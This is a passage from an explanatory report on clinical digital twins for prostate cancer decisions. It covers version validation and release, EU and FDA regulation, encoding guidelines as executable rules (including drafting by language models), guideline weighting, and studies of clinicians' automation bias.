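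The plan required the new version to meet the original targets of identifying more than 30% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly ruling out more than 80% of those without it (specificity). The new version also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one on either measure, after allowing for chance. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

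| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The new version passed. It gave the same answer as the old version for 96.7% of patients and a different answer for ten. The published percentages imply that eight of those ten answers changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that the update did no serious damage, but only weak evidence that it helped.

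The paper also reports a significance test with a p-value of 1.00. The test appears to compare how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both, so it couldn't have detected a difference in accuracy.

A margin of 10 points is generous when the sensitivity is only 41%. With this number of patients, a version that found about four fewer of the 83 cases could probably still have passed. The subgroup checks were exploratory, and the group that relied on the fallback included only eight people with the disease. In patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions found only 11.8% of cases, so the extra inputs did not help in the group where the disease is hardest to detect.

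The test patients came from registries and trials that recruited between 2005 and 2018, and the team had already used their data to validate the first version. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fairer. But the test can't detect changes in scanners or patients since 2018, and it becomes less independent each time a company learns from its results.

### European rules

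Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a "significant change" to a device's software can require a new conformity assessment, the check that a device must pass before sale. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for a "substantial modification". Retraining a twin every year could count as either. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, report that the resulting paperwork and costs often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose models never change.

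The AI Act makes an exception for changes that the company defined at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points to two difficulties. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of these changes has to be, and its idea of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in the device regulation. Under that regulation, companies manage changes through their quality systems and notified bodies, the independent organisations that carry out the assessments.

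The law is also still changing. In July 2026, EU legislators adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delays the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems until August 2028. It also lets the European Commission limit those requirements where device law already protects patients equally well, and the Commission has until August 2027 to settle the details. In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the device regulation. That proposal was still in the legislative process when Freyer and colleagues reviewed it in late August 2026.

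They welcome the proposal but think it solves only part of the problem, because a company can plan only for changes it can foresee. The proposal leaves out software that learns continuously. A twin that retrains once a year on the same inputs is an easier case, because its developers can describe the procedure in advance even though they can't know what models it will produce.

### Releasing and withdrawing a version

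Whatever the law requires, a hospital needs to know which version of the twin produced each result. Otherwise it can't tell whether a result changed because the twin was retrained or because new data came in. It can do this by freezing every version, including the base models, fusion weights, recalibration curves and guideline rules, and attaching the version number to each forecast.

The hospital also has to keep some patients out of training permanently. If every finished record goes into the digital cohort and every model trains on the whole cohort, no unseen patients remain for testing. The split has to be by patient, since a man under monitoring may have records from several years. It makes sense to keep a fixed older test set to detect lost abilities and a recent one, which the hospital renews, to detect drift.

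The team should set pass marks for calibration, missed cancers, unnecessary biopsies and clinically important subgroups before seeing any results. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the one it would replace. If each update only had to come within three percentage points of the previous version's sensitivity, five updates could lower sensitivity by 15 points without any of them failing.

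Before release, the new version can run silently, calculating a risk for every new patient while the urologist sees only the current version's result. This quickly reveals technical faults and shows how many men would cross the biopsy threshold. It is less useful for comparing accuracy, because the current version still determines who gets a biopsy. If only the current version recommends a biopsy, the result shows which version was right, but if only the new one does, there is usually no biopsy to check it against. Silent testing also can't show how doctors would respond to the new forecasts, but releasing the new version to a few randomly chosen clinics first would help show this.

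Releasing a new version also affects patients the twin has already assessed. The FDA suggests that companies consider rerunning stored cases on the new version and telling patients and doctors about clinically important differences. Otherwise, if retraining moves a man's result across the biopsy threshold, his urologist won't find out until his next PSA test.

If the new version does badly, the hospital needs to be able to return to the previous one, and should decide in advance what would trigger this. Returning is easy if the hospital kept the whole frozen version, but records collected while the faulty version was in use remain in the digital cohort, and they reflect its influence on who got a biopsy. If every record has a version number, developers can find the affected ones and exclude or adjust for them. The previous version may also no longer suit the clinic if the laboratory has since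 changed its PSA test.

Monitoring after release has to cover subgroups as well as the average, and it is slow for small groups. For example, a twin might give biopsied men over 75 an average risk of 40% when 60% of them turn out to have cancer. A hospital with 40 such men a year would find 24 cancers instead of the expected 16, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A hospital with ten would find six instead of four, which would happen by chance about one time in six. The smaller hospital would need about four years to collect the same evidence, and a twin that retrains every year would have changed several times by then. Hospitals can shorten the wait by running the same version and pooling their results, but only if they don't each retrain it locally. Otherwise, a small hospital may be better off retraining less often.

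## How an informed twin uses clinical guidelines

An informed twin contains clinical guidelines, so its answer for the same patient can change when a panel of experts revises a guideline and developers update the twin's copy. Doctors fill gaps in a guideline with their own judgement, but a program can't, so developers have to turn the text into a computer-interpretable guideline, a set of rules that a computer can run on a patient's data.

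### From a sentence to a rule

Suppose a guideline reads: "Offer a biopsy to men with a raised PSA and a suspicious MRI, unless they are unlikely to benefit." Real guidelines can be as loosely worded as this invented one. A urologist understands it at once, but a developer has to settle many details before an informed twin can apply it.

| Part of the sentence | What the developer has to decide |
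|---|---|
| "Offer" | Whether this is a strong recommendation or one option among several, and how good the evidence is |
| "men" | Age limits, and whether men who have already had a biopsy count |
| "a raised PSA" | The threshold, how old the result may be, and whether a second test has to confirm it |
| "a suspicious MRI" | Whether a PI-RADS score of 3 is enough or only 4 and above |
| "unless they are unlikely to benefit" | Which life expectancy is too short, who estimates it, and which other exceptions apply |

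The finished rule might look like this:

```
IF   age is between 50 and 75
AND  the latest PSA is above 3 ng/ml and under 3 months old
AND  the PI-RADS score is 4 or 5
AND  there was no urinary infection around the time of the PSA test
AND  estimated life expectancy is over 10 years
THEN offer a biopsy (strong recommendation, moderate evidence)
```

Every number in it is a medical decision that the panel left open, and a programmer could easily make one without noticing. The last line matters too, because a rule that doesn't separate strong recommendations from weaker ones presents a suggestion as an instruction. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), for example, uses "offer" for strong recommendations and "consider" for weaker ones.

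Missing facts cause a different problem, because some rule languages treat anything absent from the record as false. If nobody recorded a urinary infection, the program treats the patient as uninfected and recommends the biopsy. If nobody entered a PI-RADS score, the rule doesn't apply, and the urologist may take the lack of a recommendation to mean that no biopsy is needed. The rules therefore need three possible values for each fact (yes, no and unknown), and the twin should show which fact is missing.

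### Formats for writing the rules

Computer scientists have been designing formats for such rules since around 1990. Arden Syntax stores each decision as a separate module that lists its trigger, required data, logic and resulting action. It suits alerts, such as a warning that a man with a very high PSA has no urology appointment. PROforma describes a whole process of care as linked tasks, which collect data, weigh the arguments for and against each option, or carry out an action. This is closer to what John Smith needs as he moves from a PSA test to a scan and perhaps a biopsy.

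With both formats, the hospital still has to find the data. A rule may refer to "the latest PSA", but each hospital stores that value under its own name. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health records, reduces this problem by giving a laboratory result the same structure everywhere. Clinical Quality Language (CQL) is a language for writing conditions such as "the most recent PSA within three months". A FHIR-based guideline combines these conditions with templates for the recommended actions, so a hospital can, in principle, import the guideline instead of writing its own version.

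*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies from 2001 to 2025 and found a gradual move from the older formats towards FHIR. It describes encoding by hand as error-prone and taking months. None of the studies showed a validated system that connected every step, from finding new evidence to producing tested rules, in a working guideline programme.

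Much of a patient's record is free text, which CQL can't process. *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* adds a language model that searches clinical documents for supporting facts and returns a yes or no to the CQL program. In a feasibility test, the larger of two models was more accurate, mainly because it gave far fewer false positives. An exact rule can still give a wrong recommendation if the language model misreads a document.

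### When a language model writes the rules

Language models could shorten the months it takes to encode a guideline. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 translate the diagnosis and staging parts of NICE's pancreatic and lung cancer guidelines. The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then the relations between them, such as "has this symptom" or "offer this scan". It then used these terms and relations to write rules, guided by six worked examples.

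One NICE recommendation is to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over with weight loss and at least one of seven other signs, such as back pain or new diabetes. The model's rule kept the age limit, the weight loss, the list of signs and the words "consider" and "urgent". Three clinicians compared each rule with the original in this way.

For lung cancer, an average of 54.8% of the translations were judged fully correct. A simpler method that produced the rules in one step scored 58.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pancreatic rules were better, but all the worked examples came from the pancreatic guideline, so the lung cancer result better indicates what to expect from a new guideline.

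Most errors were omissions, and invented content was rare. A rule would omit the word "urgent", or recommend surveillance without naming the disease. The model also failed to encode that a CT scan should come before draining the bile duct. This pattern is worrying because a rule with a missing word still looks sensible, so reviewers are less likely to notice it than an invented treatment.

The team then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. The correct answers contained 77 recommendations. The system produced 59 of them, missed 18 and added seven incorrect ones. Seven of the 18 misses were the same recommendation, which the system missed in every patient who should have received it. Gupta and colleagues attribute most errors in this test to the step that extracted facts from the descriptions, not to the rules. A software fault in either step affects everyone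 with the same condition, whereas a doctor's slip affects one patient. The 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the test did not check the rest.

A pathway depends on the links between rules as well as on each rule. *Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) converted a prostate guideline into a graph in which each link leads from one step to the next under a stated condition. The method found 87.5% of the correct links, and 69.0% of the links it produced were correct. Existing methods using the same underlying model scored 16.1% and 19.6% on these two measures. Errors still add up along a path, because if each link has an 87.5% chance of being found, independently of the others, a path of four links is complete only 59% of the time. These results also come from a single guideline.

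### Rules or a language model at the bedside

Developers could skip the rules and have a language model decide from the guideline and the patient's record. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a system in which a language model extracts the facts, a fixed program applies the rules, and the language model writes up the answer. On one benchmark, that system reached the reference conclusion in 96.3% of cases, compared with 83.7% for the best method that left the decision to the same language model. With a second language model, the figures were 92.2% and 75.0%.

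The system was again weakest at getting the facts right. In a set of 1,000 lung cancer cases, it identified the exact stage in only 18% to 32%, depending on the model and the language of the record. This was better than the alternatives but far too low for clinical use. Even a correctly applied rule that chooses treatment by stage will then often select the treatment for the wrong stage.

These tests used small models with seven or eight billion parameters, so we can't infer much from them about how well the strongest models of late 2026 would follow a guideline. Even if those models did well, fixed rules would still have the advantage that the same facts always lead to the same recommendation by the same path, which a doctor can inspect. Lu and colleagues used strong models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to draft the rules, then ran structural checks and example cases, reviewed the code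 themselves and froze it before the evaluation. Having models draft the rules and people review them is probably the most sensible division of labour at the moment, because people only have to check the rules once for each edition of the guideline.

### A recommendation is not a probability

Nitschke and colleagues describe using the finished guideline rules as a weighted base model, a filter on the twin's output, or a check after treatment.

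As a base model, the guideline gets a weight in the fusion model, which averages the models' answers. John Smith's three models gave a combined risk of 0.515. Suppose the guideline has a weight of 0.25, which leaves 0.75 for the other three together. If a recommendation for biopsy counts as 1 and one against as 0, the result is

$$0.75 \times 0.515 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.64 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.75 \times 0.515 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.39$$

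The urologist sees a risk of 64% or 39%, although nobody has measured anything new. If the original estimate of 51.5% was well calibrated, about 52 of every 100 men with John Smith's results have high-grade cancer, whatever the guideline recommends.

The calculation mixes two different quantities. A recommendation depends on the probability of disease and also on what the patient stands to gain or lose. If a biopsy brings a benefit $B$ to a man with cancer and a harm $H$ to a man without it, it is worthwhile on average when

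$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

For a healthy man of 62, finding the cancer might bring nine times as much benefit as an unnecessary biopsy does harm, so the threshold for a biopsy is 10%. For a man of 84 with severe heart failure, it might bring only half as much benefit as the harm, so the threshold is 67%. If both men have a 52% risk, a good guideline recommends a biopsy for the first man and not for the second. The weighted average would then be 64% for the younger man and 39% for the older one, even though they are equally likely to have cancer.

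The average also gives the guideline much more influence than its weight of 0.25 suggests. Whenever the guideline recommends a biopsy, the displayed risk is at least 25%, even if the other models give a risk of zero, so a urologist who acts at 10% would always order one. When the guideline recommends against a biopsy, the displayed risk still exceeds 10% if the other models give a combined risk above 13.3%.

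Developers could replace the 1 with the share of men who turned out to have cancer among those for whom the guideline recommended a biopsy. If that share were 45%, the guideline would contribute 0.45, and John Smith's result would be 0.50. The average would then include only probabilities, but the PI-RADS score, which already influences two of the three models, would count a third time. It is simpler to show the recommendation beside the risk without changing the risk.

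Averaging a guideline's output with those of other models makes more sense when the guideline classifies a disease, because the outputs then describe the same thing. For example, a fusion model can reasonably combine a rule that identifies a type of tumour from its genetic markers with a classifier that estimates the probability of that type.

### Guidelines as filters and as checks

When a guideline works as a filter, the models make their forecasts, and the rules then remove any option the guideline does not allow. For example, the twin might forecast the longest survival with a drug that would be dangerous for a patient with weak kidneys. The filter removes that drug from the list but does not change the survival forecasts.

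The doctor should still see the removed option and why it was removed. The kidney result behind the removal may be out of date, or the patient may have a good reason to accept the risk. Developers also have to decide what to do with treatments that the guideline doesn't mention. If the filter blocks them all, a new drug stays off the list until the guideline panel meets again. It seems better to block only what the guideline advises against and to label the treatments it doesn't mention as "not covered by the guideline".

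Using a guideline as a filter doesn't help with choosing among the options it permits. In Lu and colleagues' system, rules return the decisions that the guideline permits, and a language model chooses among them. On a benchmark where several options often remained, the system answered about 70% of the questions correctly, less than half a percentage point better than the best method without fixed rules.

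A filter can also hide a bad model unless someone counts how often it removes the twin's preferred treatment. Removing it for three patients in 100 is a useful safeguard, but if the filter removes it for 30, either the model or the rules are badly wrong, and the hospital should find out which.

After treatment, the program compares the care a patient received with what the guideline recommended. It has to use the edition in force on the day of the decision, or last year's patients will appear to have had the wrong treatment under this year's rules.

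Care that differs from the guideline is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose the guideline recommended a biopsy for 200 men, and 40 didn't have one. A nurse who reads their records might find that 18 declined, 12 were too ill, seven had the biopsy at another hospital and three were overlooked. The clinic's adherence looks like 80%, but the useful result is finding the three men who were overlooked.

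### What the guideline added in the Heidelberg group's experiments

Brandl, Nitschke and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized and Evidence-Based Clinical Decision Support System Using Ensemble Learning*, tested a fusion model of this kind on two public datasets.

| Dataset and task | Set-up | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland, heart disease | Main result | 0.94 (0.91–0.97) |
| Cleveland, heart disease | Models split by how informative the data are | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) |
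| Cleveland, heart disease | Models split by medical procedure | 0.94 (0.91–0.96) |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), glioma | Guidelines included | 0.93 (0.92–0.95) |

Combining several models worked about as well as other published methods on the Cleveland data, a small, much-used dataset. Giving each model the data from one medical procedure, which is how data reach a real twin, reduced performance little or not at all. The group demonstrated the benefit of guidelines only on the glioma data, where combining the models with guidelines gave a higher AUC than the guidelines alone. The combination was also more accurate than an ensemble without guidelines, and its precision and recall were better balanced.

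The study's abstract gives no figures for these gains, and both comparisons need careful interpretation. A yes-or-no guideline provides only one point on the curve from which researchers calculate the AUC. If it identifies 90% of glioblastomas and correctly rules out glioblastoma in 90% of other tumours, its AUC is the average of the two, 0.90. A risk score that does equally well at the same threshold, but also grades the patients on either side of it, would have an AUC of about 0.965 if the scores for glioblastomas and for other tumours followed bell curves of equal width. The score can therefore have a higher AUC than the guideline without improving diagnosis at the threshold where doctors act.

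The gain over the data-only ensemble is in accuracy, which depends on the threshold. The guideline's vote shifts borderline patients to one side of the threshold or the other. Moving the data-only ensemble's threshold, or recalibrating the ensemble, might have had some of the same effect.

The current classification of gliomas depends heavily on whether a tumour has a mutation in a gene called IDH, and since 2021 the World Health Organization's definition of glioblastoma in adults has excluded tumours with the mutation. Most of the TCGA labels come from diagnoses that pathologists made before 2021, largely from the tumours' appearance under the microscope.

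| Diagnosis under the microscope | IDH mutation | No IDH mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-grade glioma | 40 | 10 |
| Glioblastoma | 3 | 47 |

A simple rule that calls every tumour without an IDH mutation a glioblastoma matches the microscope diagnosis for 87 of the 100 tumours. If the labels came from the IDH test instead, the rule would match all 100 by definition, and the result would be useless as evidence. The older microscope labels avoid this circularity, but some of the 13 disagreements may be cases where the guideline is right by today's definition and the label is out of date.

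The data-only models probably also had the IDH result as an input. If so, the guideline gave the ensemble a rule for using that marker but no new information about any patient. The rule helps most when there are too few patients for the models to learn it from the data, so the gain should shrink as the cohort grows. A stronger test would predict an outcome that the guideline doesn't define, such as survival.

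The experiments also can't show how much weight a guideline deserves. Nitschke and colleagues report that, in the same work, the group compared several ways of setting the weights, from simple accuracy weighting to a neural network, and found no significant difference in performance.

### An earlier twin for multiple myeloma

Multiple myeloma is a bone marrow cancer that tends to come back after treatment, so doctors often have to choose the next drug combination from a long list. In *A digital twin model for evidence-based clinical decision support* (2023), Grieb, Schmierer and colleagues designed a twin for these decisions. The twin uses a knowledge graph to connect data sources, specialised modules and medical knowledge, including guidelines.

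The Heidelberg group cites Grieb and colleagues' twin as an example built for one disease whose technical implementation has been described, while the group's own design is meant for any disease. Grieb and colleagues' article is a methods paper. It is good evidence that developers can build guidelines into a twin's structure, but a clinic would need separate evidence that patients do better with the twin.

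Myeloma also shows the limits of guidelines. After several relapses, the best treatment depends on which drugs the patient has had, in which order and with what side effects, and few trials cover any particular history. HemaGuide, the system in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, therefore combines guidelines with a store of earlier patients' cases. It turns the summary prepared for a meeting of specialists into a structured case, then uses one of three tools, for guideline-based, advanced or molecular decisions. Similar cases can help where no guideline applies, but they are as open to confounding as other hospital records.

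### Checking the rules

Rules that match the guideline word for word can still conflict with each other or leave gaps. If one rule covers PSA values below 10 and another covers values above 10, a man with exactly 10.0 gets no recommendation. People reading the rules one at a time rarely notice such problems, but a computer can check every combination of inputs. Four PSA bands, five PI-RADS scores, and a yes or no for family history and for an earlier biopsy make only 80 combinations. Altammami and colleagues report that automated logic checks have found contradictions and gaps that human reviewers missed. Some of these are in the guideline itself, so the checks could help the panel as well as the developers.

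A twin's copy of a guideline goes out of date even if it is perfect. Panels typically take 18 to 24 months to produce a guideline, according to Altammami and colleagues, and new trials continue to appear during that time. If a panel publishes a new edition every two years and developers need six months to encode and test it, the twin runs the old edition for a quarter of the time. The twin should display the edition and date next to each recommendation, and developers should be able to switch off a single rule quickly if a new trial shows that it is harmful.

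The guideline's text can contain mistakes too. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes a check of 28 cancer guidelines updated in 2025, in which one language model listed suspected errors, a second reviewed the list, and the researchers verified what remained. A team encoding a guideline could run such a check first, to avoid copying a wrong dose from the text into the rules.

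Patients with several diseases need more than one guideline. Suppose John Smith received a stent in a heart artery two months ago and takes two drugs that prevent blood clots. The prostate guideline recommends a biopsy, which can cause bleeding, and the heart guideline recommends not stopping the drugs yet. Both rules are correct. A twin that contains only the prostate guideline would recommend the biopsy without flagging the conflict. A twin with both guidelines needs a way to detect it. The number of possible conflicts grows quickly, since five guidelines form ten pairs and each pair may contain many rules that interact. Trials often exclude patients like these, so there may be no evidence about which rule should take priority, and the twin should hand the conflict to the doctors.

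Developers often validate a guideline-based system by how often it agrees with doctors. *Recent Advances in Leveraging AI for Scalable and Extensible Biomedical Knowledge Management*, a review, describes a gastric cancer system built from Chinese treatment guidelines that matched the decisions of a team of specialists in 92.96% of past cases. This suggests that the system encodes the guidelines correctly. But if the specialists followed the same guidelines, a system that reproduces them will agree with the specialists whether or not the treatment helps. The other 7% of cases are more interesting because the system either missed something the specialists knew or offered an improvement. Only the patients' outcomes could show which, and these are hard to interpret because each patient received only one treatment.

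### Could a twin test the guideline?

Nitschke and colleagues suggest that a twin could help validate guidelines. They reason that if a twin regularly forecasts a better result from another treatment than the recommended one gives, the recommendation may be wrong.

The more closely doctors follow a guideline, the less information their records contain about the alternative. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug for patients with a certain marker, and 95% of them receive it. Almost all the twin's data on these patients then comes from people who took the drug. The other 5% may have been too frail for it or may have refused it, which would confound a comparison. With the bounds that Cornish and colleagues applied to digital twins, the records would narrow the death rate without the drug only to a range 95 percentage points wide.

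A twin that includes a guideline is also poorly suited to testing it. Suppose the data-driven models give a man a 4% risk, and the guideline, which has a weight of 0.25, recommends a biopsy. The twin displays a combined risk of 28%, which hides the disagreement. Anyone who wants to test the guideline has to switch off its branch first.

Some comparisons are possible, because guidelines have thresholds. Patients just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, but the guideline treats them differently. Suppose it recommends a drug when a blood value reaches 50. Just below 50, 20% of patients get the drug and 30% relapse. Just above it, 80% get the drug and 24% relapse. The recommendation lowered the relapse rate by 6 points and raised the use of the drug by 60 points, so the drug itself seems to prevent relapse in about

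$$\frac{0.30 - 0.24}{0.80 - 0.20} = 0.10$$

or 10 in every 100 of the patients whose treatment depended on the threshold. With 1,000 patients on each side, the 6 points have a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10. This is useful for deciding whether the threshold should move, but it doesn't apply to patients with values of 20 or 90. It also fails if doctors nudge borderline values over the line to get the drug for sicker patients.

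Randomised trials offer a cleaner test. Suppose a trial randomly assigned 400 patients to one of two treatments. By chance, about 200 of them will have received the treatment the twin would have advised. If 70% of those 200 did well, compared with 60% of the others, the success rate was 10 percentage points higher when treatment matched the twin's advice, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 19. Researchers can do the same calculation for the guideline. But if the twin and the guideline agree for 320 of the patients, the comparison between them rests on the other 80, which is far too few to detect a difference of 10 points.

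*Training and validating a treatment recommender* (2025) proposes using trial data to build and test decision support for treatments that are not yet in clinical use. The method needs only data already collected in the trial. However, the trial was small, and the paper concludes that the predictions need to be more robust.

A twin can usefully identify recommendations that deserve a closer look. Overturning one usually takes a trial, or at least a careful study of patients near a guideline threshold, and the panel would have to weigh the result with all the other evidence.

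### When the guideline and the prediction disagree

Suppose John Smith's twin estimates a risk of 4%, but the guideline recommends a biopsy. The urologist needs to see both and find out why they conflict, because the right response depends on the cause.

| Cause | What the doctor might find | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong or missing fact | The rule used a PSA from before an infection was treated | Correct the fact and run the twin again |
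| A patient outside the guideline's scope | He has already had treatment for prostate cancer | Set the recommendation aside and record why |
| An outdated rule | A newer edition uses a different threshold | Use the new edition and alert whoever maintains the rules |
| An unreliable forecast | Few similar men in the cohort, or models that differ widely | Follow the guideline, or order another test |
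| Different values | He fears a missed cancer more than the guideline assumes, or less | Discuss it with him |

If none of these explains the conflict, the guideline is a reasonable default for choosing a treatment, because it usually rests at least partly on randomised trials, while most twins learn from records in which doctors chose the treatment. There is less reason to prefer the guideline for a diagnosis, since a risk model that is well calibrated in this clinic may describe John Smith better than a rule with two thresholds. Nitschke and colleagues intend their twin to supplement guidelines, not replace them.

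When the twin and the guideline disagree, hospitals learn much more if the guideline is the one recommending a test. If it recommends a biopsy for 100 men to whom the twin gives a 4% risk, and most have one, the results will soon show whether about four have cancer or 15. If the twin gives a risk of 40% and the guideline advises against a biopsy, most of the men will stay untested, so the hospital will find very few of the cancers that the guideline missed.

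Doctors using the Heidelberg design can set their own weights, including the guideline's, which raises a question of authority because a small difference can decide a case. For a man whose other models give a risk of 8%, a guideline weight of just over 2% lifts the displayed risk above 10% when the guideline recommends a biopsy.

Automatic retraining shouldn't set the guideline's weight either. A panel that recommends biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer accepts that up to nine in ten of the men nearest the threshold will have no cancer. If the fusion model weighted each source by how often its answer turned out to be right, it would count each of those biopsies as an error and reduce the guideline's weight, even though the panel chose to be cautious.

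A named group, including clinicians who know the guideline and people who maintain the models, could be responsible for the rules and any weights. The group should test each change on past patients, record the reason for it and release it as a new version. A urologist can overrule the guideline for John Smith and note why, without altering the twin for everybody else. Rules that protect against serious harm, such as not giving a patient a drug they are allergic to, shouldn't have a weight, because no forecast should be able to override them.

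## Clinicians' review, device rules and liability

The urologist makes the final decision about John Smith's biopsy, however the twin and the guideline are combined. Nitschke and colleagues therefore leave ultimate responsibility with the clinician and call the twin "supportive, not prescriptive". They expect explanations and confidence intervals to help clinicians judge when to rely on the twin and when on their own expertise.

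That position includes a legal claim and a claim about behaviour. Regulators and courts decide the legal claim, and they assign duties to developers and hospitals regardless of what a design paper proposes. The claim about behaviour holds only if doctors notice when the twin is wrong, which researchers can test.

### How doctors handle wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. It can lead a urologist to order a biopsy because of a faulty twin's 40% estimate, which is an error of commission, or to overlook a suspicious result because the twin raised no alert, which is an error of omission.

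In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to check its output. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For one group, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group with unaltered advice. These scores cover all six cases, so if the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the group's scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

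Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases its wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Asking doctors to commit to an answer first therefore doesn't eliminate these errors. Time pressure didn't make them more common, although it seemed to make them larger.

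Explanations of a model's output have helped clinicians less than the Heidelberg group hopes. In the clearest test, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, which they diagnosed correctly 73% of the time without help. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 points. When the advice came with heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9 points below the starting level, and the small difference could be due to chance. Some of the maps highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have alerted the clinicians that the model was unreliable.

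Doctors can use a confidence figure as a warning only if it is low when the twin is wrong. A twin whose cohort lacks a patient's rare tumour subtype can give a narrow range that excludes the true growth rate, and a careful reader would trust the twin more because the range is narrow. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores helped people trust a model more when it was more reliable, but didn't make their decisions more accurate. The participants were members of the public predicting incomes, so the result may not apply to clinicians.

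These studies used written cases or stored images, and the participants knew that no patient would suffer. Still, they suggest that a doctor's review removes some of a twin's errors and lets many through. Suppose a urologist alone makes the right decision for 80% of men. With the twin, the urologist is right for 95% of men when the twin is right and for 40% when it is wrong. If the twin is right 90% of the time, the result is

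$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.895$$

This is better than 80%, but the men for whom the twin is wrong do much worse than they would have without it. If the twin's accuracy falls below about 73%, perhaps after a bad retraining, the urologist would do better alone. Review by a doctor therefore can't replace testing the twin.

### What the urologist needs to see

Errors in John Smith's own data are the easiest for a urologist to catch, because the urologist knows the patient. Each property of the twin also gives the urologist something different to check for errors.

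| Property | Error the urologist might catch | What the screen has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The twin relied on an old PSA value, or had few similar men to learn from | The inputs and their dates, any missing inputs, the range around the risk, the number of similar men and how accurate the twin was for them |
| Evolving | The risk rose although nothing about the patient changed | The version, the date and reason of the last change, and the old version's answer on the same data |
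| Informed | The rule doesn't apply to this man | The rule itself, the facts that triggered it, its edition and date, its exceptions, and any fact recorded as unknown |

The Heidelberg dashboard already covers part of the first row but needs an addition for the second. If retraining raises a man's estimate from 9% to 12%, the dashboard could show "9% under the previous version" beside the new figure, so that the urologist doesn't look for a change in the patient's body.

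This can't all go on one screen. The urologist could start with the risk, its range and any warning, and open the rest when something looks odd.

Other errors can't be detected from a single patient. Suppose the twin gives 30 of a urologist's patients a 10% risk of cancer when their true risk is 18%. The urologist would expect three cancers and find about five, but even if the forecasts were correct, five or more would occur by chance about one time in six. Explaining John Smith's forecast would not reveal the error. Finding it requires comparing forecasts with outcomes across many patients, so the hospital has to make that comparison. The review *AI-Enabled Digital Twins in Healthcare* (2026) attributes recurring failures less to weak computing than to mismatches between evidence, uncertainty, governance and the authority to decide.

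### When a twin is a device in the United States

Decision support software can be exempt from device regulation in the United States if it meets four criteria in a 2016 law. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation of these criteria.

1. The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
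2. It works with medical information, such as test results, reports, clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on them.

Many twins fail the first criterion. The FDA's examples of devices include software that plans radiotherapy from a patient's scans, builds 3D models from scans to plan surgery, or estimates blood flow through a narrowed artery from a CT scan. In John Smith's twin, the radiomics model and the program that scores the MRI are device functions. A PI-RADS score that a radiologist has written in a report counts as medical information, so a model can use it without failing this criterion.

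A series of PSA results is harder to classify. The FDA treats a single laboratory result as information and frequent measurements as a pattern, with a continuum between them. In its examples, heart-damage tests repeated over 24 hours fall on the device side. PSA tests six months apart are probably separate pieces of information, but the guidance does not mention them.

The third criterion has changed the most. The National Law Review reported that the 2022 guidance counted a risk score or probability for a specific disease as a specific output, so the software producing it was a device. Software that gives a specific output or directive still fails this criterion under the 2026 guidance, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls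 the changes "a bit confusing", and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency doesn't define "clinically appropriate".

In its guidance's examples, the FDA would not oversee a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program is a device that the agency will oversee if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or adds genetic data with no established relevance. By analogy, John Smith's clinical calculator, which uses no images, probably would not need FDA review. That isn't a legal exemption, because the guidance isn't binding and the agency could change its position.

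For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends telling the professional what the inputs are, how the developers built and tested the algorithm, which patients the data came from, and what is missing or unexpected in the patient's record. It also recommends giving the date or version of any guidelines. In one example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is still a device because the doctor can't see which inputs it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or what drove the recommendation.

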